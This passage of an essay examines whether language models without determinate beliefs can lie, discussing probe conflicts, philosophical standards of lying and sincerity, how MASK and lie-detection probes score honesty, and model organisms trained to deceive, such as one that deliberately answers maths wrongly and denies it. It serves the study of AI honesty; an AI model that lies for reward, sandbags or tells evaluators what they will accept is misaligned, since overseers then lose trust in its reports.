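Tran also examined 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked again. Asking repeatedly corrected only two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Many of these persistent errors were probably guesses that the model repeated because it had to answer, rather than firm false beliefs. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94 per cent of these questions, compared with 62 per cent of those it had consistently answered correctly.

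### The experiment still missing

Tran chose the 81 questions because the errors persisted, not because a probe conflicted with the answers. Tran also did not test inference or choice. A brief search found no study that selects claims on which a probe conflicts with the model's answers and then measures inference, choice and stability on those claims.

1. Researchers choose several thousand claims that have practical consequences, such as opening hours, drug interactions and the locations of cities. They put each claim to a capable model in several wordings and record its stated answers.
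2. They apply a probe with three outcomes to the claim and to its negation, and keep the claims on which the answer and the probe confidently disagree.
3. They match each of these claims with one on the same subject about which the answer is just as confident but the probe agrees.
4. For every claim in both groups, they ask questions that depend on it without mentioning it, give the model tasks in which it has to act on the claim or against it, and repeat the direct questions after irrelevant text and after a challenge.
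5. They alter the activations that the probe reads and repeat the tests.

The second step needs care because real conflicts may be rarer than probe errors. Suppose a model affirms 10,000 claims and its activations represent 100 of them as false. A probe that is right 98 per cent of the time will find 98 of these conflicts, but it will also misclassify 198 of the other 9,900 claims, so about two thirds of the apparent conflicts will be mistakes. The researchers could remove many of these mistakes by keeping only the conflicts that a second probe, trained on different data, also finds.

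The format of the text can also affect how many conflicts a test finds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a truth probe that was trained on plain text and applied to chat-formatted text. The probe still separated true statements from false ones, but all its scores shifted, so keeping the old cut-off could by itself create conflicts. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, so the selected claims should include some unlikely truths and some plausible falsehoods.

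Most of the tests should take place in new conversations. If the model has just said that a museum is closed on Mondays, it can copy this into its next answer, which would make its dispositions look more unified than they are. The researchers could then add the reminder test suggested for Model Y.

The matched claims show how consistent the model is when the probe agrees with its answers. If the model reasons and chooses in line with its answers just as often when the probe disagrees, it believes* what it says, and the conflicting probe readings are not evidence about its beliefs*. If it consistently reasons and chooses against its answers when the probe disagrees, it believes* the opposite of what it says.

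When results are mixed, researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to check whether one degree of belief predicts the model's responses as well for the conflicting claims as for the matched ones. If it does, the model is unsure. If it doesn't, they should reword the questions, as suggested for Model Y, to rule out the possibility that the model has no belief*. A model would be a real Model Y if it still answered that the museum is closed on Mondays, and still booked visitors in on Mondays, however the questions were worded.

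## Whether a speaker without a determinate belief can lie or be honest

Suppose researchers run this experiment and find a real Model Y. A traveller asks it about the museum, and it says the museum is closed on Mondays. He makes other plans, then learns that the museum is open on Mondays and that Y books most other visitors in for that day. He will probably feel that Y lied to him, but lying usually depends on what the speaker believes, and Y has no determinate belief about the museum's hours.

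### Three standards and two speakers

*Epistemically exploitative bullshit* gives the usual definition of lying, on which a speaker lies when she tells someone something she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. Some philosophers don't require the intention to deceive. In one of the *Godfather* films, a witness called Pentangeli tells a US Senate committee that he never knew a godfather, although he has already signed a statement saying the opposite. The philosopher Andreas Stokke counts this as a lie even though Pentangeli does not expect to deceive anyone about what he says, according to *Lying and Insincerity*, a review of Stokke's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

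Both definitions require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, argues that philosophers have taken this requirement too much for granted. At least three standards relate a speaker's words to its beliefs:

- By the strict standard, a lie is an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false.
- By the weak standard, a lie is an assertion of something the speaker does not believe to be true.
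- By the honesty standard, an honest speaker asserts only what it believes.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the strict standard to define the knowing falsehoods that its probes are meant to detect. Marsili discusses the weak standard as Thomas Carson's proposal. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses the honesty standard to define an honest AI system.

The table applies each standard to a speaker who flatly asserts p.

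| Standard | Speaker plainly lacks a belief about p | Speaker is in between |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not a lie | No definite answer |
| Weak | A lie | No definite answer |
| Honesty | Not honest | No definite answer |

Marsili's example of a speaker who plainly lacks a belief is Nick, a politician who has no idea what the letters LGBT stand for. When a journalist asks for his opinion, Nick says that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. He isn't lying by the strict standard, because he doesn't believe this is false, but he is lying by the weak standard, because he doesn't believe it is true either. Marsili thinks Nick is clearly not lying and that the weak standard is therefore too broad. But Nick isn't being honest, so a speaker can be neither lying nor honest. The weak standard doesn't allow for this, because it counts as a lie every assertion that the honesty standard rules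 out.

Standards of honesty that depend on what a speaker believes are vague because "believes" is vague, so there is no definite answer to whether an in-between speaker meets them. If a ride admits only tall people, there is no definite answer to whether someone borderline tall qualifies, however precisely we measure him. Likewise, there is no definite answer to whether Juliet asserts only what she believes when she says that the races are equally intelligent.

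The strict standard sometimes gives a definite answer. Juliet has in-between beliefs about both equality and inequality, but when Schwitzgebel had half forgotten his old telephone number, he plainly did not believe that it was some other number. If he had recited it correctly, he would not have been lying by the strict standard, although there would be no definite answer to whether he fully believed what he said.

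The table also depends on how we treat borderline cases. Schwitzgebel's convention for two-valued logic counts "she believes p" as false unless she determinately believes it, which makes the table's two columns identical. Juliet is then lying by the weak standard whenever she sincerely defends racial equality, which is a good reason not to combine that standard with the convention.

Definitions of deception raise the same problem. On one common kind of definition, a speaker deceives someone by intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the speaker does not share. Suppose a car dealer has no idea whether a car's brakes are new, but says they are to make a sale. The buyer believes him, and the brakes are old. The dealer has deceived the buyer, although he had no belief either way. If he were instead in between about whether the brakes were new, this definition would not settle whether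 he deceived the buyer. A definition that required him to believe the brakes were old would not count the original case as deception.

In-between believers can sometimes lie. Suppose Ben tells a rival that the bridge is open so that she will be late for a meeting. He has to have the closure in mind to plan this, and Schwitzgebel allows that when Ben remembers the email, all his dispositions may briefly fit the belief that the bridge is closed. Ben can then determinately believe that it is closed while he tells the lie, and still drive towards it the next morning.

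Another option is to define lying by what the speaker knows. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts a model as lying when it knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one. If Schwitzgebel is right that Ben knows the bridge is closed without fully believing it, this definition could cover some in-between speakers. But the paper measures lying as one minus the probability of a correct answer when the prompt supplies an intent to lie. A model that answered correctly 30 per cent of the time under such a prompt would score 0.7, even if the prompt had confused it on some of the questions.

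### Sincerity as present judgment

Most people would be reluctant to call Juliet's defence of equality insincere. One explanation is that sincerity depends on what a speaker judges to be true as she speaks, rather than on the whole pattern of her dispositions. Stokke holds a view of this kind, which he calls "shallow insincerity". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks someone who says p while consciously believing not-p is insincere, even if her unconscious beliefs support p to some extent. The reviewer connects this with responsibility, since people can answer for their conscious motives and explicit beliefs. By the same reasoning, Juliet's unnoticed biases would not make her insincere.

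In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) argues that implicit states can sometimes determine whether an utterance is sincere. He imagines a speaker who is convinced that his friend Peg ought to have a golden bathtub, but would be ashamed to admit it, even to himself. When people are discussing her birthday present, the speaker says, "A golden bathtub would be nice," and thinks he is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that the hidden belief can determine what the speaker means, so that he is making an assertion. Since an assertion is sincere only if the speaker has the belief it expresses, the hidden belief can also determine whether he is sincere.

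This need not make Juliet insincere. Unnsteinsson focuses on which attitude produces an utterance, and when Juliet argues for equality, that attitude is presumably her considered opinion. Her bias would matter more if it shaped her argument, for example if she kept choosing weak arguments for equality without noticing.

Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that none of the familiar accounts of insincerity works, because all of them face counterexamples. On the simplest account, an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker does not believe it. On other accounts, an insincere speaker does not express a belief in p, does not believe that she believes p, does not assent to p, or does none of these things. Juliet's case suggests a problem for the account that requires her to believe that she believes p. If she read Schwitzgebel and came to doubt that she really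 believed in equality, her next defence of it would be no less sincere. The account based on assent is closest to Stokke's, so even for people it isn't safe to assume that present judgment settles whether a speaker is sincere.

It is hard to say what would count as present judgment in a language model. Stokke's account of insincerity refers to conscious attitudes, so if models have none, they cannot be insincere in his sense. Applying the account to models requires a substitute for conscious judgment.

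A model's stated answer can't be the measure of its judgment, because every answer would then match the judgment and no model could be insincere. The conclusion of the model's written reasoning is a better measure, since the answer can differ from it. If a model reasons that a museum is open on Mondays and then tells a traveller that it is closed, we have some evidence of insincerity. But the reasoning is also output, and a model could write misleading reasoning too.

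*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers another substitute, "default belief", meaning a stance that the model's ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask the assistant each question five times and keep only questions for which its answers are correct. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, for instance when the model plays a character who holds a false view.

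By this test, Model Z is lying when it says, to earn points, that the museum is closed on Mondays, because it says the opposite everywhere else. Model Y is honest, because it says the museum is closed with or without a reward. These verdicts about sincerity seem right, but "default belief" is a misleading name for what the test measures. The test is based only on what the assistant says, so it would assign Y a belief that its bookings don't support. The character is also a difficult case, because a model that is openly playing a part may not be asserting anything, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying.

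Schwitzgebel also suggests that sincerity may require a smaller cluster of dispositions than belief does, but he doesn't say which ones. For a model, a plausible cluster would include giving the same answer to different people, giving it without a reward, reaching it in written reasoning, and defending it against objections. This standard is more demanding than the default-belief test and does not require consciousness. Researchers could then call Y sincere without deciding what Y believes.

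### Lying with partial belief

Marsili argues that lying comes in degrees because belief does. In one of his examples, Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels thinks it slightly more likely than not that the cat is dead (a degree of belief of 0.6), but he knows how much Erwin loves the cat and says no. Niels doesn't believe outright that his answer is false, so by the strict standard he isn't lying. But Marsili thinks we have grounds to call the answer a lie, because Niels is inclined to think the opposite of what he said.

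The weak standard would count Niels as a liar, but also someone who says that a cat is alive because she thinks it probably is. Marsili proposes that a liar must believe the statement more likely to be false than true. If $c(p)$ is the speaker's degree of belief in p, this comes to roughly

$$c(p) < 0.5.$$

Niels is lying, because his degree of belief that the cat is alive is 0.4. Marsili hesitates to set the boundary between lying and not lying at an exact number, because people cannot distinguish such small differences in degree of belief. He also sets Nick's case aside, because Nick has not assessed his statement and so has no definite opinion about how likely it is to be true.

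This proposal works well for a model that is merely unsure. If a model flatly says that a museum is closed, the proposal counts it as lying if its degree of belief that the museum is closed is 0.3, but not if it is 0.7. Juliet and Model Y are harder to classify because no single degree of belief describes either of them.

Marsili's other kind of intermediate lie does not cover them either. In the example, Mickey tells Daisy that Donald is not bald to persuade her to date Donald, although Mickey thinks Donald is nearly bald. Mickey has no doubts about how much hair Donald has. His statement is a borderline case because "bald" is vague. The claim that a museum is closed on Mondays isn't vague in this way, but it is vague whether Y *believes* it.

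A speaker can be close to disbelieving p and still assert p sincerely. In her daily life, Juliet often behaves like someone who thinks the races are unequal, but she sincerely argues that they are equal. This is a problem for extending Marsili's idea to say that an assertion of p is more insincere the closer the speaker's profile is to that of someone who believes not-p. The extension would also be hard to apply to Y, which is close to a believer in its direct answers and close to a disbeliever in its bookings, because there is no neutral way to combine the two. A speaker's profile shows how reliably her words predict the rest of her conduct, but to show that she is insincere, we would also need evidence about why she said them.

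### Disclosing the division

Even if Juliet isn't lying, a student who hears her defend equality may conclude that she will grade black students fairly. Philosophers usually distinguish lying from misleading someone with a statement one believes. Marsili recalls the story of Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who truthfully tells a woman that a blue Lincoln Continental was parked outside Mrs Jones's house last night, to make her think her husband has been unfaithful. If an intention to mislead is enough for insincerity, speakers can be insincere while believing what they say.

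A flat assertion can also mislead people about the speaker. Schwitzgebel, following several other philosophers, says that professing a belief commits us to some future self-regulation. People who hear us expect us to act accordingly. When Y tells a traveller that the museum is closed on Mondays, the traveller can reasonably expect Y not to book him a Monday visit.

An in-between speaker who wanted to be fully honest could therefore describe the division without deciding whether they "really" believe the claim. Juliet might say, "The evidence for equality is compelling, but I tend to underrate my black students' work, so I grade essays without names." Y could say that the museum is closed on Mondays and warn the traveller to check the date of any booking Y makes.

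Such a disclosure sounds paradoxical when stated briefly. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which a similar sentence may be reasonable. A woman on a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, but she still steps back and expects the glass to give way. Her evidence supports saying that the skywalk is safe, and her reactions support adding that she doesn't believe it. Some philosophers think a person can rationally hold this combination of attitudes.

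Zheng and colleagues also asked language models what an imaginary speaker could say. When her evidence supported p but she did not believe it, the models answered that she could assert not-p, and could not assert either p or the sentence that expresses both sides. The experiment did not test what the models would say about themselves. If a model's own reports follow the same pattern, developers may have to train it specifically to disclose a division.

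Disclosure also requires the speaker to know about the division. Juliet may know about hers, but Ben doesn't realise that he is about to drive to the wrong place. If Y cannot detect that its bookings conflict with its answers, it can't intend to hide this from the traveller. The company that deploys Y can test for the conflict, though, and is misleading its customers if it finds one and says nothing. Disclosing every lapse would be excessive. Model X almost always avoids Mondays in its bookings, so a traveller who assumes that it will act on its answer will rarely go wrong.

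### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who do not care whether what they say is true. Nick is a good example because he only wants the journalist to think he knows what he is talking about. Stokke refines the idea by arguing that a bullshitter lacks concern for the question under discussion, so someone can take care to say only true things and still be bullshitting. He also accepts that a speaker can lie and bullshit at the same time.

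Many speakers who lack a belief can be faulted for bullshitting, which means speaking without regard for the truth. If a model has no information about a small town and confidently names its mayor, we can criticise it without showing that it believes the answer is false. *Honesty and the Truth* argues that an act is honest only if the person performing it intends to express the truth. By this standard, a bullshitter isn't being honest even when the statement happens to be true.

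But someone with an in-between belief can still care about the truth. Juliet has studied the research on intelligence closely because she wants to know the truth, and Kaipeng examines the Stoics' arguments each time he returns to them. Their failure is that they don't apply their conclusions in the rest of their lives.

Caring about the truth is a mental attitude, so attributing it to a language model can be as difficult as attributing a belief. Researchers can instead test whether a model's answers respond to evidence. If Y stopped saying that the museum was closed after reading a notice about new opening hours, its answers would not be indifferent to the truth in this limited sense, whether or not its bookings also changed. The small logic model that always said YES fails this test, so it is fairer to call its answers indifferent to the truth than to call them lies.

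The test needs to cover the situations in which people will rely on the model. A sales assistant might correct itself about a museum's opening hours but praise every product regardless of its reviews. We could then call the assistant indifferent to truth when it talks about products, without concluding the same about everything else it says.

### Truthfulness as an alternative to honesty

Evans and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by judging AI systems mainly by truthfulness. A truthful system says only what is true, whereas an honest one says only what it believes. An evaluator can check a system's statement about when a museum opens by finding out the opening time, without deciding what it would mean for the system to have a belief about it.

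Another reason Evans and colleagues give for preferring truthfulness is a problem they call "strategic delusion". A system that is rewarded for saying something false and penalised for saying what it doesn't believe has an incentive to believe the falsehood. It would then pass an honesty check but fail a truthfulness check, because it would still be misinforming people.

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for claiming that a product is safe and checks its honesty by asking the same question in several ways. Training could make the assistant's answers consistent without changing how it handles the product in other tasks. The assistant might then be in between believing and not believing that the product is safe. An honesty test that requires a determinate belief would give no definite result, even if the product is dangerous and the assistant's claim is therefore false.

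No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues recommend a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods". A false statement is negligent if it was too likely to be false and the AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize this. Y's answer is probably negligent if the museum is open on Mondays and lists those hours on its website. If the museum changed its hours that morning without telling anyone, the answer is false but not negligent.

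They also redefine a lie by an AI system as a false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. This covers an assistant whose training favoured whatever claims sold the most products, even if it has no beliefs about them. It also covers Z if the museum is open on Mondays, since Z says "closed" to earn points. Y has nothing to gain from its answer, so it isn't lying in this sense, although it may still be negligent.

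*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* reports that people in all three countries judged a false belief nearly as acceptable to assert as a true one, provided that the speaker held it for good reasons; merely believing it was not enough. People seem to object mainly to claims made without good reason, which suggests that the standard of negligence is closer to ordinary opinion than a demand for truth would be.

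A truthfulness standard requires somebody to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship or propaganda. They favour rules that prevent only egregious falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. The standard also helps little with questions that nobody can yet answer, which are the ones where people would most like to know whether a system is sharing its real opinion.

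Truthfulness also cannot fully replace honesty. In-between belief is an exception to Evans and colleagues' claim that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. What Juliet says about race is true, but there is no definite answer to whether she believes it. Similarly, if the museum really is closed on Mondays, Y's answer is truthful, even though Y may still book a traveller's visit for a Monday.

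Facts about belief also matter when a system describes its own beliefs. If a travel-booking system says "I believe that the museum is closed on Mondays", an evaluator cannot check whether it believes this by visiting the museum. If the system is in between believing and not believing it, the statement is neither clearly true nor clearly false. A description of what the system will probably say and book would be easier to check and more useful to the traveller.

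### Whether the in-between verdict excuses dishonest systems

Someone might object that the in-between verdict gives companies a convenient defence. A company whose assistant misled thousands of customers could say that the assistant had no determinate belief and therefore did not lie.

The defence would often fail on the facts. A conflict between an answer and a probe reading does not show that a model is in between, and neither does a false answer that the model gives only when it has something to gain. Z has a clear belief* that the museum is open on Mondays, so its answers may be lies by the strict standard. The company would need to show that the model was divided across many situations, including ones where it had nothing to gain.

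Smolin and Wilder note that definitions of deception presuppose beliefs. They found that, for the most capable models, a single degree of belief usually predicted a model's judgments and decisions well. This makes it less likely that such models' beliefs are often divided, but a model could still be divided on a particular claim, especially one where training has rewarded a certain answer.

The defence that a model had no determinate belief, when correct, rebuts only the charge of lying, and only if lying requires determinate belief. The company may still have released a system that made negligent statements, ignored evidence or concealed a known conflict between its answers and its internal representations. Similarly, a surgeon who operated with shaking hands could not defend herself by saying she did not intend to hurt the patient.

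Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, explains why being in between need not exempt a subject from the norms of belief, such as giving up a claim when the evidence turns against it. She discusses people with delusions, some of whom insist on a claim but do not act on it. Someone with the Capgras delusion, for example, may say that an impostor has replaced her husband, yet calmly share a bed with him and never call the police. Tumulty thinks many such people are in between believing and not believing.

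On her view, the norms are part of what defines each belief. Fully believing p means living up to what people expect of someone who believes p, and an in-between subject falls short. She compares this to singing "Tea for Two" badly. We can tell the singer that he is out of tune without finding some other song that he is singing correctly.

Tumulty adds that we ascribe beliefs partly to influence each other. When we tell Juliet that someone who believes in equality should not grade like that, we are asking her to grade in line with what she says or stop saying it. If she is trying to change her grading and has a good chance of succeeding, Tumulty thinks we can appropriately ascribe the belief to her, although it is not yet flatly true that she has it. In the extreme case, a person who cannot change apologises sincerely, says what she ought to do, and admits that she currently can't do it.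 Honesty may require a similar disclosure from a divided speaker.

The important question is how a subject responds when someone points out the conflict. The response does not have to be a good one, because a person who argues that the evidence against her is unreliable still treats her claim as something that evidence bears on. Not responding at all is more worrying. Tumulty cites a study in which interviewers presented people with evidence against their delusions. Of the 33 who sometimes acted on their delusions, 9 ignored the evidence and 12 changed how convinced they were. Of the 56 who did not act on them, 45 ignored the evidence and 8 changed how convinced they were. Tumulty concludes that many people with delusions exercise little of the control over their attitudes that would make it appropriate to ascribe a belief to them.

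A traveller could challenge Y in the same way by asking why it has booked him a Monday visit to a museum it says is closed. Y might change the booking, look up the opening hours, or explain that the museum opens on public holidays and that this Monday is one. Any of these responses would be some reason to treat Y as subject to the norms of belief. If Y repeated that the museum was closed and left the booking in place, its answer would be little more than words.

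But correcting a model in one conversation may not affect the next. Juliet can remember a complaint about her grading and resolve to do better, while Y may book the next traveller in on a Monday even after a complaint. The norms then have to work through the people who can change the model. Y's developers can retrain it, add a check to its booking system or withdraw it, all without first establishing what it believes.

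## How honesty tests treat answers without a determinate belief

To count a model's lies, researchers need to know what the model believes about each question as well as what it said. On some questions it may have no determinate belief. Researchers can count its answers to those questions as honest, count them as lies or leave them out, and their choice can affect which of two models looks more honest.

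### How MASK finds a belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They call a model accurate if its beliefs are true, so an accurate model can still lie.

The test has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. In one conversation, a prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false about the proposition. The researchers find out what the model believes in separate conversations:

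1. They ask a neutral question about the proposition three times.
2. If the proposition can only be true or false, they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Another language model, acting as a judge, works out which answer each reply commits the model to. A remark like "some people say" commits it to nothing.
4. If all the replies agree, the researchers credit the model with a belief. If the replies conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief".

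Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated results agreed with theirs 86.4 per cent of the time.

They skip these questions when the prompt itself supplies the facts. For example, the model reads in the prompt about the secret service agent that there has been an incident, and the researchers assume that the model believes it. That assumption is doubtful if Gemini took the scene to be fiction, as it seemed to.

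The two indirect questions make a large difference for a divided model. Suppose Model Y, which affirms that the museum is closed on Mondays 96 per cent of the time but reasons from this only 35 per cent of the time, takes the test, and its replies are independent. It would give the same answer to all three direct questions about 88 per cent of the time, but it would pass all five questions only about 11 per cent of the time, so MASK would usually record "no belief". MASK has no indirect questions for propositions about numbers, such as the price of a ticket, so it would usually record a belief for a model divided in the same way about one of these.

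Model X, which reasons from the claim 94 per cent of the time, would pass all five questions about 78 per cent of the time. So the test would sometimes record "no belief" for a model that believes* the museum is closed. The same label also covers models with no information about the museum, models that are unsure about it, and divided models like Y.

### How MASK scores a missing belief

Ren and colleagues use the usual definition of lying, but they build the intention to deceive into the prompts and do not test for it separately. If they find no belief, there is nothing for the model's statement to contradict, so they don't count it as a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies either. The honesty score is

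$$1 - P(\text{lie}),$$

where $P(\text{lie})$ is the number of lies divided by the number of all examples, including those with no belief. A model with no consistent beliefs at all would get a perfect score.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which gives small models an advantage. Two models from early 2025 or before illustrate this. The honesty scores below are 100 minus the published lie rates.

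| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the lowest lie rate, but it was also explicitly honest less often than almost any other model. Among answers that were either honest or lies, it lied 49 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The "neither" column combines evasions with missing beliefs, so the table doesn't show how many of Llama's answers had no belief behind them.

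Ren and colleagues recognised the problem and recalculated the scores without the no-belief cases. In the original results, models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (rank correlation about −0.6). Excluding the no-belief cases weakened the correlation but left it negative. The correlation disappeared on a stricter version of the test, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. So part of the apparent decline in honesty with scale came from how the test treats cases where a model has no belief.

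They also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with the labels 83.6 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the test finds real lies, but the check covered only answers already classified as honest or lies, so it doesn't show whether the "no belief" label is correct.

### The criteria for belief in *Telling FIBS*

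*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, describes probes that detect knowing falsehoods. It defines a conversation as containing a knowing falsehood if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive. The definition is broader than the usual idea of a knowing falsehood because the statement doesn't have to be false, so a model that tries to say something false and is accidentally right still counts.

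The researchers say that a model believes a statement in a given context if any one of three criteria applies:

- **Contextual evidence.** The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result that says so.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The conversation contains some pressure that they expect to make the model deny the statement, and the model very probably affirms it once they remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
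- **Training.** The model performs well on training text that it could not predict well without having internalised the statement.

This list doesn't specify when a model lacks a belief or has an in-between one, or what to do when the criteria conflict. Suppose a model learned in training that a museum is open on Mondays, but a search result in the conversation lists it as closed. Read literally, the criteria imply that the model believes both things, so it knowingly asserts a falsehood whichever answer it gives. The researchers presumably expect recent evidence to replace what the model learned earlier, but a model may fail to notice the evidence or have good reason to distrust it.

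The criteria also don't require the model to use the statement in its inferences and choices. Y would satisfy neutral elicitation if it normally says that the museum is closed on Mondays and denies this only under pressure, even though it books visitors in for that day. A dispositionalist would want to see the bookings before agreeing that Y knew its denial was false.

The researchers avoid most undetermined cases by choosing their examples carefully. In all 163,016 training conversations, a reader can identify the falsehoods or honest answers from the conversation and well-known facts. When they test the probes on beliefs elicited by neutral questions, they keep only questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten. This selection is reasonable for testing a detector, which requires examples with clear labels, but we can't infer from a high score what the detector would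 do with a model like Y.

Neutral elicitation is also difficult when the pressure is an instruction. A model told to answer falsely may then rate its answer as unlikely to be true only because of that instruction. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) checks for this by giving the same model the question and its earlier answer in a new conversation, without the instruction or the reasoning, and asking for the probability that the answer is correct. This removes one source of confusion, but a single probability still can't describe a divided model like Y.

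### When training does not produce the belief

Researchers often study lying with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex.

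Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms and looked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One kind was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine form of "pleased" and wrote in its reasoning that the user was female. When it denied knowing the user's gender, it mentioned in its reasoning both the belief and the plan to deny it. The translation is better evidence of a belief than a neutral answer, because the belief affects a task in which nobody has asked about gender.

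*Telling FIBS* reports tests of its probes on seven of these models. The probes did well on most of them, but their AUC was only 63 per cent on a model that deliberately gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and denies doing so. The researchers suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. The AUC rose to 93 per cent when they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation.

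The researchers may be right that the model lacked a belief when the probe missed its lie, but if that can explain every missed lie, no result could count against the probe. The explanation needs evidence that doesn't come from the probe. They looked for such evidence with a separate method of reading the model's activations. It would also help to check whether the model uses the supposed belief elsewhere, as the translating model did.

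### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Developers might train models to report their beliefs honestly instead of testing them for lies. This is hard when a model has information that its developers can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that some training methods cannot guarantee honesty.

They represent what a model believes by a causal model of its environment, which assigns a probability to every value of every variable. They also assume that this causal model contains the same variables as the real environment and that the model isn't mistaken about what it observes, so that it always has a well-defined degree of belief. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if no other answer is more probable by the model's own lights:

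$$\Pr(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \geq \Pr(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}.$$

On this definition, a model that gives "open" and "closed" a probability of 0.5 each is honest whichever it says. Friedl and colleagues interpret every question as a request for the model's best guess, so uncertainty never makes an answer dishonest, even if the model states it without hedging. They acknowledge that one could instead interpret a question as asking whether the model believes any answer, in which case the honest reply would sometimes be "no".

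Suppose developers train a model to say whether code is correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable model will learn to predict the engineer if the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, for example on very subtle bugs, the model *may* still learn to predict the engineer. The second result applies to any training method that doesn't favour one equally capable model over another.

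The definition of honesty depends on comparing probabilities, which a model with no degrees of belief about the code doesn't have. Such a model is neither honest nor dishonest by this definition, so the theorems don't apply to it. Friedl and colleagues raise a related problem when they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's picture of the world.

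They could reply that earlier work has proved, under certain conditions, that a sufficiently capable model must have an accurate picture of its environment. But those proofs concern an idealised agent that makes the best choice under every change in its environment. Real models don't always do this, and a model can be very capable in general yet divided about one museum, as Y is. The framework would still assign it a single probability.

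A model can learn to give whatever answer the engineer would accept even if it has no opinion about the code, because it only has to predict the engineer's opinion. Training therefore risks producing convincing falsehoods in models without beliefs too, although we could no longer call this dishonesty.

### Two models and three scoring rules

An invented example shows how much the treatment of undetermined cases can matter. Two models each answer 100 questions under pressure. Sixty of Model M's answers match a determinate belief, 15 contradict one, and 25 correspond to no determinate belief. For Model N, the numbers are 20, 10 and 70.

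| Treatment of undetermined answers | M's lie rate | N's lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no lies | 15% | 10% |
| Drop them | 20% | 33% |
| Count them as lies | 40% | 80% |

N looks more honest than M if undetermined answers don't count as lies, and less honest under either of the other rules.

When a model plainly has no belief, the strict standard for lying supports the first rule and the weak standard supports the third. If we drop the undetermined answers, we measure only how often a model contradicts itself when it does have a belief. If we then use that rate as an estimate for all 100 answers, we assume that the undetermined ones contain lies in the same proportion as the rest, which for M means 5 lies among the 25 and 20 in total. We have no particular reason to expect this, since a model that gives inconsistent answers to neutral questions may respond differently to pressure.

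Song, Ney and colleagues (2026), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, analysed a coding model's answers to 510 MASK tasks but excluded the 123 tasks on which the model lacked consistent knowledge. On the remaining 387, the model was honest 92 times, lied 237 times and was evasive 58 times. Its normalised honesty score, the share of answers that were not lies, was 38.8 per cent. With the excluded tasks included, the score would have been about 54 per cent if none of those answers counted as lies and about 29 per cent if all of them did.

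Song and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked the model to reason in a more structured way, which reduced lies from 237 to 173 and raised the normalised score to 55.3 per cent. The model improves under all three rules because the same 123 tasks are undetermined with and without the prompt. The choice of rule matters much more when researchers compare models that have beliefs about different questions.

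### What to report

Researchers could report a range instead of a single lie rate. M's would be 15 to 40 per cent and N's 10 to 80 per cent. This avoids false precision, but ranges this wide are not very informative, and N's contains all of M's.

A range also treats all undetermined answers alike, although by the strict standard only the in-between cases are borderline. Suppose further tests showed that 5 of M's 25 undetermined answers and 10 of N's 70 were in between, and that the models plainly had no belief behind the rest. The ranges would then shrink to 15 to 20 per cent for M and 10 to 20 per cent for N. The width of each remaining range shows how much the result depends on whether we count the in-between cases as belief.

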